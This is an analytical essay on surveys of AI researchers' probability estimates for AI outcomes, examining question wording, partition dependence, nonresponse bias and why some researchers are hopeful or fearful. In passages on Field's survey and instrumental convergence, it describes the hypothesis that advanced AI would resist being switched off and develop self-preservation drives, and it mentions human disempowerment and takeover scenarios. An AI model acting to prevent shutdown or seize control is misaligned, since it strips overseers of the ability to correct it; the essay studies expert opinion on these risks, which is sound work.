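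In *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis* (2005), Fox and Clemen suggested that people begin by giving every listed category the same probability and then adjust too little for what they know. In their studies the bias was smaller among people who knew more about the subject, but even leading experts in decision analysis showed it. Few AI researchers have thought extensively about AI's long-run effects, so there is no reason to expect them to avoid it.

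With five outcomes, perfectly even spreading would put 20% on each. The 2023 means are close to that for three of the five:

| Outcome | Even spreading | 2023 mean | Average belief if even spreading supplied a quarter of the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely good | 20% | 23% | 24% |
| On balance good | 20% | 29% | 32% |
| More or less neutral | 20% | 21% | 21% |
| On balance bad | 20% | 18% | 17% |
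| Extremely bad | 20% | 9% | 5% |

The 9% for "extremely bad" is less than half of the 20% an even split would give it, so respondents did not simply spread their probability evenly. An even split would also give the good and bad outcomes the same total, but 68% of respondents gave the good outcomes a higher total, and 42% gave "extremely bad" less than 5%.

A weaker pull towards 20% is still possible, and the last column of the table shows its effect. If each mean were one-quarter even spreading and three-quarters belief, the average belief about "extremely bad" would be (9% − 5%) ÷ 0.75, or 5.3%, and the impact score would rise from 0.39 to 0.52. So if partition dependence distorts the 2023 means, it makes researchers look more fearful than they are, and correcting for it would still leave an optimistic majority.

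The 64% of respondents who gave mixed answers are a more doubtful case. A researcher who sees no real chance of extinction might still put 2% on "extremely bad" because the survey lists it, which is enough to make her answer mixed. The other 36% left at least one extreme at zero, so the list of outcomes didn't have this effect on everyone.

An experiment with different categories could measure the bias. A survey team could give a random half of its respondents the usual five outcomes and the other half six, with "extremely bad" split into "human extinction" and "other outcomes about as bad". Someone who spread their probability evenly would then give the two worst outcomes a combined 33%, instead of the 20% they would give "extremely bad" on the usual list. If respondents had settled beliefs, the combined mean would stay near 9%. If a quarter of all the probability they assigned came from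 even spreading, the mean would rise to about 12%, and in a survey as large as the 2023 one, chance would rarely produce a difference that big. AI Impacts varied many other questions between random groups, but it gave everyone the same five outcomes.

### What counts as extremely bad

The outcome labels are also ambiguous. In an October 2025 methodology FAQ, AI Impacts says one of the survey's main weaknesses is that it is "not entirely clear" what sort of extremely bad outcomes respondents imagine. Some respondents wrote comments about dangers other than extinction, and AI Impacts sees some evidence that literal extinction is only a small part of what people have in mind. A headline that reports the median answer as "a 5% chance of extinction" may therefore overstate what researchers meant.

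Vague labels can also make a disagreement about values look like a disagreement about the future. Suppose two researchers both see a 70% chance of a world in which machines do all the work, everyone lives in comfort and AI systems make every important decision. One calls this extremely good because poverty has ended, while the other calls it extremely bad because humanity no longer governs itself. Their survey answers will look like opposites, although they have made the same forecast.

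The question's format can also hide disagreement. Two researchers might each give "extremely bad" a 10% chance, one thinking of an engineered plague and the other of a permanent dictatorship. Their answers would match even if each thought the other's scenario was absurd.

Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part in the 2023 survey and later regretted it. He told Scientific American that it encouraged "baseless speculation about human extinction" without describing how or when this would happen or what the AI could do. AI Impacts did test its questions beforehand, by asking trial respondents to say aloud what they thought each question meant and how they were working out an answer. Such interviews are good at finding questions that confuse people, but are less likely to reveal a label that seems clear to everyone and means different things to different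 people.

Unclear labels explain disagreement between researchers better than they explain why a single researcher gives both "extremely good" and "extremely bad" outcomes a substantial chance. That researcher is unsure about the future even under her own definitions of the labels.

### When two similar questions get different answers

In 2023, the mean answer to the general version of the direct question about extinction or disempowerment was 16.2%, compared with 9% for "extremely bad", although both medians were 5%. In 2024, the mean answer to the general version was 18.3% and the median was 10%, and Portfolio reports that 26% of respondents across all three versions gave a chance of at least 25%.

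The assumption that HLMI will exist should raise the five-outcome figure. If respondents thought HLMI had an 80% chance of ever existing, their 9% would contribute 0.8 × 9%, or 7.2 percentage points, to the overall risk. The remaining nine percentage points of the 16.2% would have to come from a future without HLMI or from weaker systems that came before it. These would then be more dangerous than HLMI itself, which few people who worry about AI believe.

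Wording is a better explanation. The direct questions mention disempowerment, whereas the five-outcome question gives only extinction as an example of "extremely bad", so some respondents may have counted a loss of human power as "on balance bad". That category had a mean of 18%, and moving two-fifths of it to "extremely bad" would close the gap. Others may not have considered disempowerment at all, because the question didn't mention it. That would be less odd than calling something as bad as extinction "on balance bad".

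The order of the questions may also have affected the answers. Respondents saw the five-outcome question near the beginning of the survey and the direct question at the end, after they had spent longer thinking about what advanced AI might do.

Another possibility is that some people guessed. Someone with no view, or no patience, might give each of five outcomes 20% but answer 50% when asked how likely a single event is. Suppose 24% of respondents did this, and the others gave catastrophe an average chance of 5.5% on both questions:

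- **Five-outcome question:** 0.24 × 20% + 0.76 × 5.5% = 9.0%
- **Direct question:** 0.24 × 50% + 0.76 × 5.5% = 16.2%

These results match the two published means, so partition dependence could account for the whole gap. But it would have to affect a minority of respondents strongly rather than affect everyone a little. If all respondents had moved about a quarter of the way towards 50% on the direct question, nobody could have answered below 12%, yet the median answer was 5%.

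There is some evidence of careless or confused answers, but not enough to explain the whole 7.2-point gap. Grace and colleagues excluded timing forecasts from 206 of 2,752 respondents (7.5%) because the probabilities fell over time, as if a milestone could be more likely to happen within ten years than within twenty. If the same share of people guessed on the impact questions, they would account for about 2.3 points of the gap, or just under a third.

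People who had thought least about the subject would also be the most likely to guess. AI Impacts found that respondents who had thought "a little" or "very little" about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines gave a median of 5% for extinction or disempowerment, the same as the whole group. People who had thought about it a lot gave similar or somewhat higher figures. This counts against the idea that ignorance produces the high answers. Comparing means would be more convincing, though, because a minority who answered 50% could raise a group's mean a lot without changing its median.

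Respondents reacted sensibly to at least one change of wording, giving lower answers when the direct question covered a shorter period. When it covered only the next 100 years, 41% gave catastrophe a chance of at least 10%, compared with 47% when it had no time limit. So the two questions about impact probably measure something real, but not precisely enough to choose between a mean of 9% and one of 16%.

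### A gap of 69 years

The survey's forecasts of timing depend on wording far more than this. In 2023, AI Impacts asked some respondents when HLMI (all tasks) would be feasible, and others when machines would be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. The combined forecast for a 50% chance was 2047 for HLMI and 2116 for all occupations, 69 years later.

An occupation is made up of tasks, so machines that could do every task should be able to do every job, or come very close. Grace and colleagues say they don't know what explains the gap between the forecasts for tasks and for occupations. They note that only respondents asked about tasks were told to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Those asked about occupations had first given dates for truck drivers, surgeons, shop workers and AI researchers, and had named a job they thought would be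 among the last to be automated. Thinking of a job that is hard to automate may have made the automation of all occupations seem more distant.

The gap persisted in the December 2024 round, for which Portfolio reports dates of 2042 and 2098. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz called the gap the weirdest part of the 2023 results, because it suggests that machines would be better than people at everything and yet go largely unused for generations. He suspects that respondents were "choosing not to think about this too hard".

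A smaller change to the same question also moved the dates. AI Impacts asked half of its respondents how many years it would take for HLMI to become 10%, 50% and 90% likely. It asked the other half how likely HLMI was within 10, 20 and 40 years. The first group's answers implied an even chance of HLMI within 17 years, and the second group's implied one within 34.

This matters for the five-outcome question because many respondents seem to have only a vague picture of the technology whose impact they were judging. Someone who thinks most occupations will survive for another 69 years after machines can do every task may be imagining something much weaker than the definition describes, and therefore less able to do good or harm.

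Wording has had its largest effect on estimates of extinction, but this was among the public, not AI researchers. Karger and colleagues (2023) asked college graduates how likely AI was to cause an existential catastrophe. Some graduates saw examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and were asked to answer in the form "1 in X". Their estimates were almost a million times lower than those of graduates who answered in the ordinary way, a drop that would turn 5% into about 1 in 20 million.

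AI Impacts gives several reasons to think its own respondents didn't make such an error. Someone who believed the chance was one in a million and felt obliged to enter a whole number would choose 0% or 1%, not 5%. Many people answered 10% or more, which would be a strange way to express a tiny chance. AI researchers are also more used to numbers than the general public is.

These are good arguments against the idea that people know what they believe but can't enter it. They are weaker against the possibility that many people have no fixed belief and take their idea of a "small" chance from the form of the question. A 5% chance seems small to someone choosing between 0% and 100%, but enormous to someone who has just read how unlikely a lightning strike is. The medians were 5% or 10% across four versions of the AI Impacts question, but all four asked for a percentage. Asking a random half of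 AI researchers for odds instead would show whether their answers are more stable than the public's. Even if the odds they gave were much lower, that alone wouldn't show that they were more accurate.

### Who answers the survey

A well-designed question can still give misleading results if the people who answer it are unrepresentative. AI Impacts received replies from 17% of the people it contacted in 2022, 15% in 2023 and 10% in 2024. These rates are unremarkable for surveys of this size. Grace and colleagues cite an analysis of 199 surveys in which the median response rate was 26%, but the expected rate was only about 10% for surveys sent to more than 20,000 people.

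But a typical response rate doesn't rule out bias. In 2023, 58% of respondents gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance. Since 85% of the people contacted didn't reply, the share among everyone contacted could in theory be anywhere from 9% to 94%. The result's reliability depends on why they didn't reply.

Critics suspect that worried researchers were more willing to take part in the survey. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the 2023 questions and declined to answer them. He told Scientific American that many came from an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective", and he objected to having to assume that high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) would be built. If many other sceptics also declined, the survey would overstate how worried AI researchers are.

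AI Impacts took several steps to prevent this. Its invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", and it offered everyone payment and sent at least four reminders. People who opened the survey could see three pages of questions before they had to answer anything, and only the third mentioned extinction. Of the 3,270 people who opened it, 492 (15%) left without answering a question. They made up only about 3% of everyone who didn't take part.

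About 95% of those who started the survey finished it, so hardly anyone can have left in protest at the questions on extinction. Even if the 5% who dropped out had been the least worried people, the medians would not have changed.

Some people may also have declined because they recognised the organisers or remembered an earlier round. In 2024, AI Impacts let people who declined explain why. Only twelve did, and two of them said they declined partly to prevent the consequences they expected from such research. One was worried about encouraging people to slow AI down, or about long-term risks distracting attention from other problems. From this small sample, AI Impacts suggests that about 10% of non-respondents might decline because of their opinions, although it thinks the true share is lower.

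If that 10% of non-respondents would all have given extremely bad outcomes less than a 5% chance, and the rest resembled the people who replied, the share giving at least 5% would fall from 58% to about 53%, and the median would still be 5%. To bring the median below 5%, about 16% of non-respondents would have to be sceptics who stayed away on purpose. Twelve people are far too few to tell 10% from 16%, but since only 3% of non-respondents are known to have opened the survey and left, 16% seems high.

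Strong self-selection may help explain why an audience at Harvard University gave a much higher estimate than AI researchers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) used an adapted version of AI Impacts' general question about extinction or disempowerment. Before the event, the audience's mean answer was 50.5%, about three times the AI researchers' 16.2%. The audience had chosen to attend, but the question also differed slightly and offered ranges instead of a blank space, and AI had advanced for more than two years since the AI Impacts survey. We can't tell how much each of these factors contributed to the difference.

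AI Impacts also looked up public information on 369 people who had replied in 2023 and 589 who hadn't. People from industry were 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents, and women 66% as common. Researchers with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to reply as the average person contacted. That fits a guess by Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, who told Scientific American that the survey was more likely to attract junior people with less email to answer. But Grace and colleagues found that seniority made little difference to how people rated extremely bad outcomes, so the shortage of senior researchers probably had little effect on those ratings.

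Mitchell also criticized AI Impacts for not inviting authors from FAccT and AIES, two leading conferences on the ethics of AI. Comparing respondents with non-respondents can't address this criticism, because neither group includes people who weren't invited. On the other hand, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* warns that expert surveys may include too many people who are optimistic about the field's potential. People who expect little from AI have less reason to make a career of it, so even a survey that every researcher answered could have this bias.

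The survey's funding also raises a suspicion of bias. Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund paid for the 2022 and 2023 rounds. Scientific American linked AI Impacts to funders who support effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with limited resources and considers AI one of the main threats to humanity's survival. AI Impacts replies that it has little reason to please funders because money for this kind of work has been easy to find. To reduce bias, it also spent about $100,000 on paying respondents, which would be a strange choice if it wanted biased results.

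The choice of questions is a more realistic concern than a funder's influence on the answers, since a funder has no obvious way to change how 2,700 strangers respond and anyone can check the anonymised answers. Dietterich complained that the survey focused on "How much should we worry?" instead of a careful analysis of risk, and the published results partly support him. They include eleven worrying scenarios and three versions of a question about catastrophe, but no matching list of benefits. This imbalance may make the survey seem gloomier than its respondents are. The five-outcome question has less of this problem because it offers two good outcomes and two bad ones.

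### Asking about events instead of labels

The Forecasting Research Institute avoids some of these problems in its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which puts new questions to the same group of experts every few months. Most of them concern events that someone could later check, with a date attached. In May and June 2026, the panel's ninth set of questions covered the harm AI might do. One asked about a catastrophe in which more than 10% of the people alive die within five years. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the median expert's estimates that AI would cause one:

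| How fast AI advances by 2030 | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slowly | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapidly | 1% | 5% | 10% |

AI is a capable assistant to human workers in the slow scenario, but in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical work, which is close to HLMI. The median expert gave that kind of AI a 10% chance of killing hundreds of millions of people this century, even when the question included a clear definition and a deadline. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that AI Impacts' choice of categories created the fear of catastrophe.

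The figures aren't a direct check on AI Impacts' 5%, though. The panel's definition of catastrophe includes events that leave 90% of humanity alive, which makes it likelier than extinction, but it excludes a permanent loss of human power in which few people die. The rapid scenario also assumes AI reaches this level by 2030, whereas AI Impacts' respondents could imagine it arriving at any time. And the panel's experts still answered in percentages, so the results don't show what they would have said if asked for odds.

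Estimates of the chance of harm from AI are much higher when the question counts smaller harms. The median expert gave a 62% chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The median was 70% among superforecasters, people with an outstanding record of predicting events, and 35% among the general public. A researcher could agree with both the 62% and the much lower figures for a global catastrophe, but she can't show which of these harms she has in mind by choosing the label "on balance bad".

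Answers to concrete questions can still depend on how the possibilities are divided up, an effect called partition dependence. The experts in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* rated 24 dangers separately, and gave 18 of them more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030. If those 18 were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe by then would be more than 85% (1 − 0.9¹⁸).

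The Forecasting Research Institute asked about all AI harm at once and got a much lower figure. Its experts thought that if a major event occurred by 2050, there was a one-in-four chance it would happen by 2031. Multiplied by the 62% chance of such an event by 2050, that gives about 16%. The figure is lower even though the institute counted events with as few as 50 deaths, while the other study's examples were a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. Both results could be right if the 18 dangers overlapped almost completely, so that one disaster counted as many of them. But people may also give a danger more probability when a survey lists it separately, just as they gave Sunday a better chance of being the hottest day when the question singled it out.

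Critics also noticed that one of the institute's questions asked experts to predict what other people would conclude, so the answers weren't simply the experts' own probabilities. The institute then revised its report and the forum post that presents the panel, *Introducing LEAP* (2025).

Precise questions don't remove the spread either. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, found that roughly half of the variation in forecasts came from disagreement between experts and half from individual experts' uncertainty. One question was about the Millennium Prize Problems, famous math problems that each carry a $1 million prize. The median expert gave AI a 60% chance of solving one, or substantially helping to, by 2040. But a quarter of the experts put the chance at 81% and another quarter put it at 30%, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting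 and Scenario Analysis*. Vague labels can't explain most of that disagreement, because it is fairly easy to tell whether someone has solved such a problem.

The institute planned to follow its questions on harm with a set on AI's benefits, and said it expected the results to be "an interesting counterpoint". Separate questions let an expert be both hopeful and fearful, because raising her forecast for a benefit doesn't require lowering her forecast for a harm. She could think AI has a 70% chance of halving deaths from cancer by 2050 and a 5% chance of causing a global catastrophe by 2100, since the first wouldn't prevent the second. To learn whether she expects AI to be good or bad for humanity overall, someone would also have to ask her how the cures compare with the catastrophe.

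## Which researchers lean hopeful and which fearful

Researchers disagree widely even when they answer the same question about advanced AI, and the reasons they disagree affect whose estimates to trust. If fearful researchers know more about the dangers, their estimates deserve extra weight, but they deserve less if those researchers chose the subject because they were already afraid. Hopeful researchers' estimates also deserve less weight if their hope comes from having a career in AI.

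### Job, region and seniority

A researcher's employer, education and seniority have little to do with how they expect HLMI to turn out. Grace and colleagues give these median answers to the five-outcome question for 2023:

| Group | Extremely good | On balance good | Neutral | On balance bad | Extremely bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Works in industry | 12.75% | 30% | 20% | 15% | 5% |
| Works in academia | 10% | 25% | 20% | 15% | 5% |
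| First degree in Asia | 15% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 5% |
| First degree in North America | 10% | 25% | 20% | 15% | 5% |
| First degree elsewhere | 10% | 25% | 20% | 17.5% | 5% |

The median probability for "extremely bad" was 5% in every group. People in industry and people who had studied in Asia were slightly more hopeful, but medians change in jumps, so gaps this small may mean little. The table also omits group sizes. On the question about dates, which fewer people received, 624 respondents had first degrees from Asia, 499 from Europe, 414 from North America and 72 from other regions.

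When AI Impacts asked directly about extinction or permanent disempowerment, researchers who had studied in Asia gave a median probability of 10%, compared with 5% for those who had studied in North America or Europe, so they were not more optimistic on every question. Women, about one in ten respondents, generally expected less extreme outcomes, both good and bad.

To compare junior and senior researchers, Grace and colleagues counted how many gave an "extremely bad" outcome at least a 5% chance. The share was 57.8% among all respondents, 59.0% among those with at least 1,000 citations and 56.3% among those with at least 10,000. The team concludes that seniority had little effect. The citation figures support that, but the figures for time in the field support it less clearly, since the share fell from 54.4% among people with at least five years in their current field to 51.4% among those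 with at least ten and 48.0% among those with at least twenty.

That decline could be real, but the paper doesn't give the size of these groups either. Its comparison of dates by time in the field covers only 208 people. If the comparison of fears used a similar number and 50 of them had twenty years' experience, chance alone would typically move their share by about seven percentage points.

Researchers also differ on when they expect high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which is a separate question from whether they expect it to be good or bad. In 2023, respondents who had studied in Asia expected HLMI 11 years sooner than other respondents, while citations and time in the field made no significant difference. Zhang and colleagues also found earlier dates among people who had studied in Asia, using 289 answers from 2019, but they warn that the result would not be statistically significant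 after correcting for the number of comparisons they made.

The same analysis tested whether optimists and pessimists expected HLMI at different times. A one-point difference in impact score was associated with only about a 3% difference in the expected time until HLMI, far less than the margin of error. So disagreement about when HLMI will arrive probably doesn't explain much of the disagreement about whether it will be good.

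### The four groups of 2012–13

Much larger differences appear in Müller and Bostrom's survey, which kept its four groups of respondents separate. These are the mean answers, with an impact score calculated from them:

| | Philosophy and theory of AI conference | AGI conferences | Greek AI association | 100 most-cited authors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers | 43 of 88 | 72 of 111 | 26 of 250 | 29 of 100 |
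| Extremely good | 17% | 28% | 31% | 20% |
| On balance good | 24% | 25% | 30% | 40% |
| More or less neutral | 23% | 12% | 20% | 19% |
| On balance bad | 17% | 12% | 13% | 13% |
| Extremely bad | 18% | 24% | 6% | 8% |
| **Impact score** | **0.05** | **0.21** | **0.67** | **0.51** |

The two groups of conference participants together gave an "extremely bad" outcome a mean probability of about 22%, about three times the 7% from the Greek association and the most-cited authors. Later surveys of machine-learning researchers found means close to the lower figure, 7% in 2019 and 9% in 2023.

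The fearful groups had attended conferences about what AI might become. That describes them better than Müller and Bostrom's contrast between "theoretical" and "technical" groups, because the vast majority of the AGI participants did technical work. Participants in the philosophy conference were often critical of claims of rapid progress, but still gave existential catastrophe an 18% chance.

Different assumptions about how quickly superintelligence would follow HLMI explain part of the gap. The median AGI participant thought it was 90% likely within thirty years, compared with 60% in the philosophy group, 55% in the Greek association and 50% among the most-cited authors. The AGI participants therefore put 52% of their probability on the two extreme outcomes, against 28% for the most-cited authors.

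That doesn't explain how each group divided its probability between the extremes. The most-cited authors thought an extremely good outcome was two and a half times as likely as an extremely bad one, whereas the AGI participants thought the two were almost equally likely. The explanation works even less well for the philosophy group, because their expectations about superintelligence were close to the technical researchers'.

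The results may also depend on who chose to reply. The conference participants knew who was asking, and about half to two-thirds of them answered. The invitation also mentioned Bostrom's forthcoming book on superintelligence. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a longstanding critic of AI and a speaker at the philosophy conference, refused to take part in what he called a "biased questionnaire". To check whether others like him were missing, the two authors pressed 28 people who hadn't replied and got three more answers, but they compared these with the earlier answers only on predicted dates.

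### Tools or agents

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed researchers to find the beliefs behind their hopes and fears. He emailed 1,090 people and received 111 replies. Most of the people he emailed had published at NeurIPS, but he also contacted about 100 PhD students, about 20 of his LinkedIn contacts and participants in an AI safety fellowship. Two-thirds of respondents were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% were safety researchers.

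He asked them how much they agreed with nine statements about AGI, which he defined as AI that is better than the best human scientists at research in science, technology, engineering and mathematics. Their answers suggested two outlooks. People who see AI as a "controllable tool" tend to think that future systems will have no goals of their own, that people can switch them off, and that talk of catastrophe is overblown. People who see it as an "uncontrollable agent" tend to think that advanced systems will develop a drive to preserve themselves and that researchers should worry about catastrophe.

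The groups' average ratings, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), include these:

| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| People can always turn off AI systems that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Future AI systems will be tools without their own goals | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
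| Drives for self-preservation and control will emerge | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

Safety researchers stand out on whether the risks are overstated and whether an off switch would work, but there were very few of them. All nine of their published averages are rounded multiples of one-seventh (1.57 is 11 ÷ 7, for example), which suggests that the averages cover just seven people. Most of them came from one fellowship.

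The two outlooks also overlap, and are better understood as the ends of a range than as two camps. Field linked two beliefs if their correlation was at least 0.25. At that level, differences in one belief account for only about 6% of the differences in the other. Among respondents, 43% agreed that catastrophic risks are overstated and 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about them, so at least 20% must have agreed with both statements, even though they belong to opposite outlooks.

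Field also tested how well respondents knew the ideas behind fears about AI. One was **instrumental convergence**, the prediction that advanced AI systems with very different final goals would pursue many of the same intermediate ones. A system built to cure cancer and a system built to make money would both fail if someone switched them off, so both would have a reason to prevent that.

According to the paper's summary, only 21% of respondents had heard of the term, but in the detailed results 37% knew at least a little about it, so at least that many had heard of it. The other 63% had never heard of it or knew nothing about it beyond the name, so most respondents were still unfamiliar with it. The least concerned respondents were also the least familiar with safety ideas.

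Field concludes that safety researchers should first explain these ideas better when they address other AI researchers. But recognising a term isn't the same as understanding the argument. A researcher who has never heard of instrumental convergence may have thought carefully about whether a machine would resist being switched off, and one who knows the term may just have heard it from friends.

### Knowledge or self-selection

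Each side can blame the disagreement on the other's ignorance. Field suspects that unconcerned researchers haven't encountered the arguments for concern. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, 55% of the 671 respondents asked thought concerns about future risks from AI were due largely or almost entirely to misunderstandings of AI research.

Lack of knowledge can't be the whole explanation, because some of the best-informed people disagree. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for their work on neural networks. Hinton and Bengio warn that AI could endanger civilisation, while LeCun, as Field notes, puts the risk of an existential catastrophe at effectively zero.

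Among less famous researchers, those who have thought more about the subject seem somewhat more fearful. In 2023, those who had thought about it "a lot" or "a great deal" gave a median 9% chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment, compared with 5% for those who had thought about it little or very little.

The five-outcome question appears to show a much larger difference, but the published figures conflict. In one table, 71% of the 1,113 people who had thought more gave "extremely bad" a probability above 10%, compared with 34% of the 621 who had thought less. In another, the median is 5% for both groups, but if 71% of a group had answered above 10%, its median would be above 10% too.

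The 71% also doesn't fit the overall result. If it were correct, the two groups would together account for about 1,000 of the roughly 1,030 respondents who gave "extremely bad" at least a 10% chance. Allowing for rounding, that leaves no more than about 5% of the remaining 970 people giving that answer, which is hard to believe when at least a third did in each of the other two groups. Until someone recalculates the 71% from the published data, the gap between 9% and 5% on the direct question is safer evidence.

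Even that gap could arise either because researchers who study the risk learn that it is larger than they had assumed, or because people who already fear it choose to study it. Grace and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell which explanation is right. The second clearly fits the safety researchers in Field's survey, since few people would apply for an AI safety fellowship if they thought the danger was imaginary.

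Researchers disagreed about the danger of AI long before safety research was a career. Müller and Bostrom cite a poll of 67 British and American computer scientists, published in 1973 by the AI pioneer Donald Michie. Of those who answered a question about the risk that intelligent machines would eventually take over human affairs, about half called it "negligible" and most of the others "substantial". Self-selection into safety research can therefore explain why fearful researchers now gather in that part of the field, but not why some researchers are fearful in the first place.

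Comparing specialists with outsiders doesn't settle the matter either. In 2022, Karger and colleagues asked several groups how likely AI was to cause human extinction by 2100. Grace and colleagues report that the median was 0.38% among 88 superforecasters, 3% among AI experts and 4.75% among 15 specialists in existential risk. The superforecasters hadn't built careers on AI or its dangers, so they had less reason to favour one answer. They had also spent less time on the subject, so their low figure could reflect either neutrality or lack of knowledge.

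### The interests of people who build AI

Self-interest and self-selection may partly explain why some researchers are hopeful. Someone who has spent ten years building AI systems and owns shares in the company that sells them would find it uncomfortable to conclude that those systems might kill everyone. People who expect AI to do great good are also more likely to join the industry.

The 2023 medians for researchers in industry and academia differ only slightly, and only on the good outcomes. Both groups gave "extremely bad" a median of 5%, and their medians also matched on the direct question about extinction or disempowerment. If commercial interest had a strong effect, researchers in industry should be clearly more hopeful. In Field's survey, people in industry agreed slightly more that catastrophic risks are overstated (3.57, compared with 3.27), but the industry figures appear to come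 from only 14 people, and chance alone would typically produce a gap that large.

Academics are a poor control group, though, because they may consult for companies, hope to work for one, or depend on grants awarded because AI looks promising. In a 2023 survey of 216 computer science professors, which Grace and colleagues also cite, 72% were optimistic about where AI would end up and 17% were pessimistic. Either the professors share some of industry's interest in AI's success, or researchers have reasons for optimism that don't depend on who employs them.

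Safety researchers also have a stake, since their jobs and funding depend on other people taking the danger seriously. Discounting every opinion from someone with a stake would leave few informed opinions on either side, and having a stake doesn't make someone wrong.

### Why a single survey cannot separate the explanations

Suppose that some young researchers will go on to study AI risk and others won't. A survey team asks both groups for the chance of catastrophe now and again in five years, when the first group has become risk researchers. The answers would differ depending on which explanation is right:

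| Explanation | Future risk researchers, now | Others, now | Risk researchers, in five years | Others, in five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Studying the risk raises people's estimates | 5% | 5% | 15% | 5% |
| People with high estimates choose to study it | 15% | 5% | 15% | 5% |

A team that ran only the later survey would get 15% and 5% in both cases, and would need the earlier answers to tell them apart. Likewise, a single survey of company staff can't show whether they became more hopeful after they were hired or were already hopeful when they applied.

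Few surveys have followed the same researchers over time. Zhang and colleagues have impact scores from 68 researchers who answered in both 2016 and 2019. Their average score was 0.48 in 2016 and changed by less than 0.01 by 2019, with a margin of error of about 0.18 either way. This is some evidence against a general shift towards hope or fear in those years. But the average could also have stayed the same because some researchers became more worried and others less, and 68 people are too few to compare those who took up safety research with those who didn't.

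A larger panel study could start with new PhD students, before most of them have chosen a specialty or an employer, and survey them every year. Researchers who moved between universities and companies would be especially informative. If their estimates of the chance of catastrophe fell after they joined a company and rose after they left, that would suggest that the job affects their estimates.

Random assignment would give even stronger evidence, because people would not have chosen whether to study the risk. Field tried a small version of this, giving each respondent one of four short passages at random. Three were warnings about advanced technology, and the fourth was an ordinary news article about AI. Respondents rated the nine statements before and after reading. With 111 people, each passage had about 28 readers, so the experiment could detect only a large effect. A few minutes of reading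 is also a weak substitute for years of study.

An AI safety fellowship with more good applicants than places could choose among them by lottery, which would better test whether the fellowship makes people more fearful. The winners and losers would start out, on average, equally interested and equally worried. If the winners gave catastrophe a higher probability than the losers a year later, the fellowship would have to be the cause. The winners might still have been influenced by pressure from worried colleagues rather than better knowledge, so the organisers would also need to ask which arguments had changed their minds.

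### Researchers at the leading companies

All these comparisons probably underrepresent the people who work most closely with the most advanced systems, because AI Impacts invites researchers who have published at certain venues, and the leading companies now publish less there.

Industry researchers who do publish were also less likely to reply in 2023. The 2019 survey had less of this problem, since about 35% of both respondents and non-respondents worked in industry, but it overrepresented academics and PhD students.

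Giving more weight to the industry researchers who did reply wouldn't fix this. "Industry" covers anyone from a bank's data scientist to someone training a company's largest model, and the survey's industry median may be a poor guide to the views of people who train such models. Staff at the leading companies could be more hopeful than other researchers because they believe in the product, or more fearful because they have seen what unreleased systems can do. These companies also employ safety teams, whose members may have joined because they feared advanced AI.

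Their absence probably has little effect on the field's average. Suppose the missing researchers make up 5% of the field and would give "extremely bad" a mean probability of 30%, compared with 9% in the 2023 survey. Including them would raise the overall mean to about 10%. But the 9% would then be a very poor guide to the views of people inside those companies, who decide how to build and test the most advanced systems.
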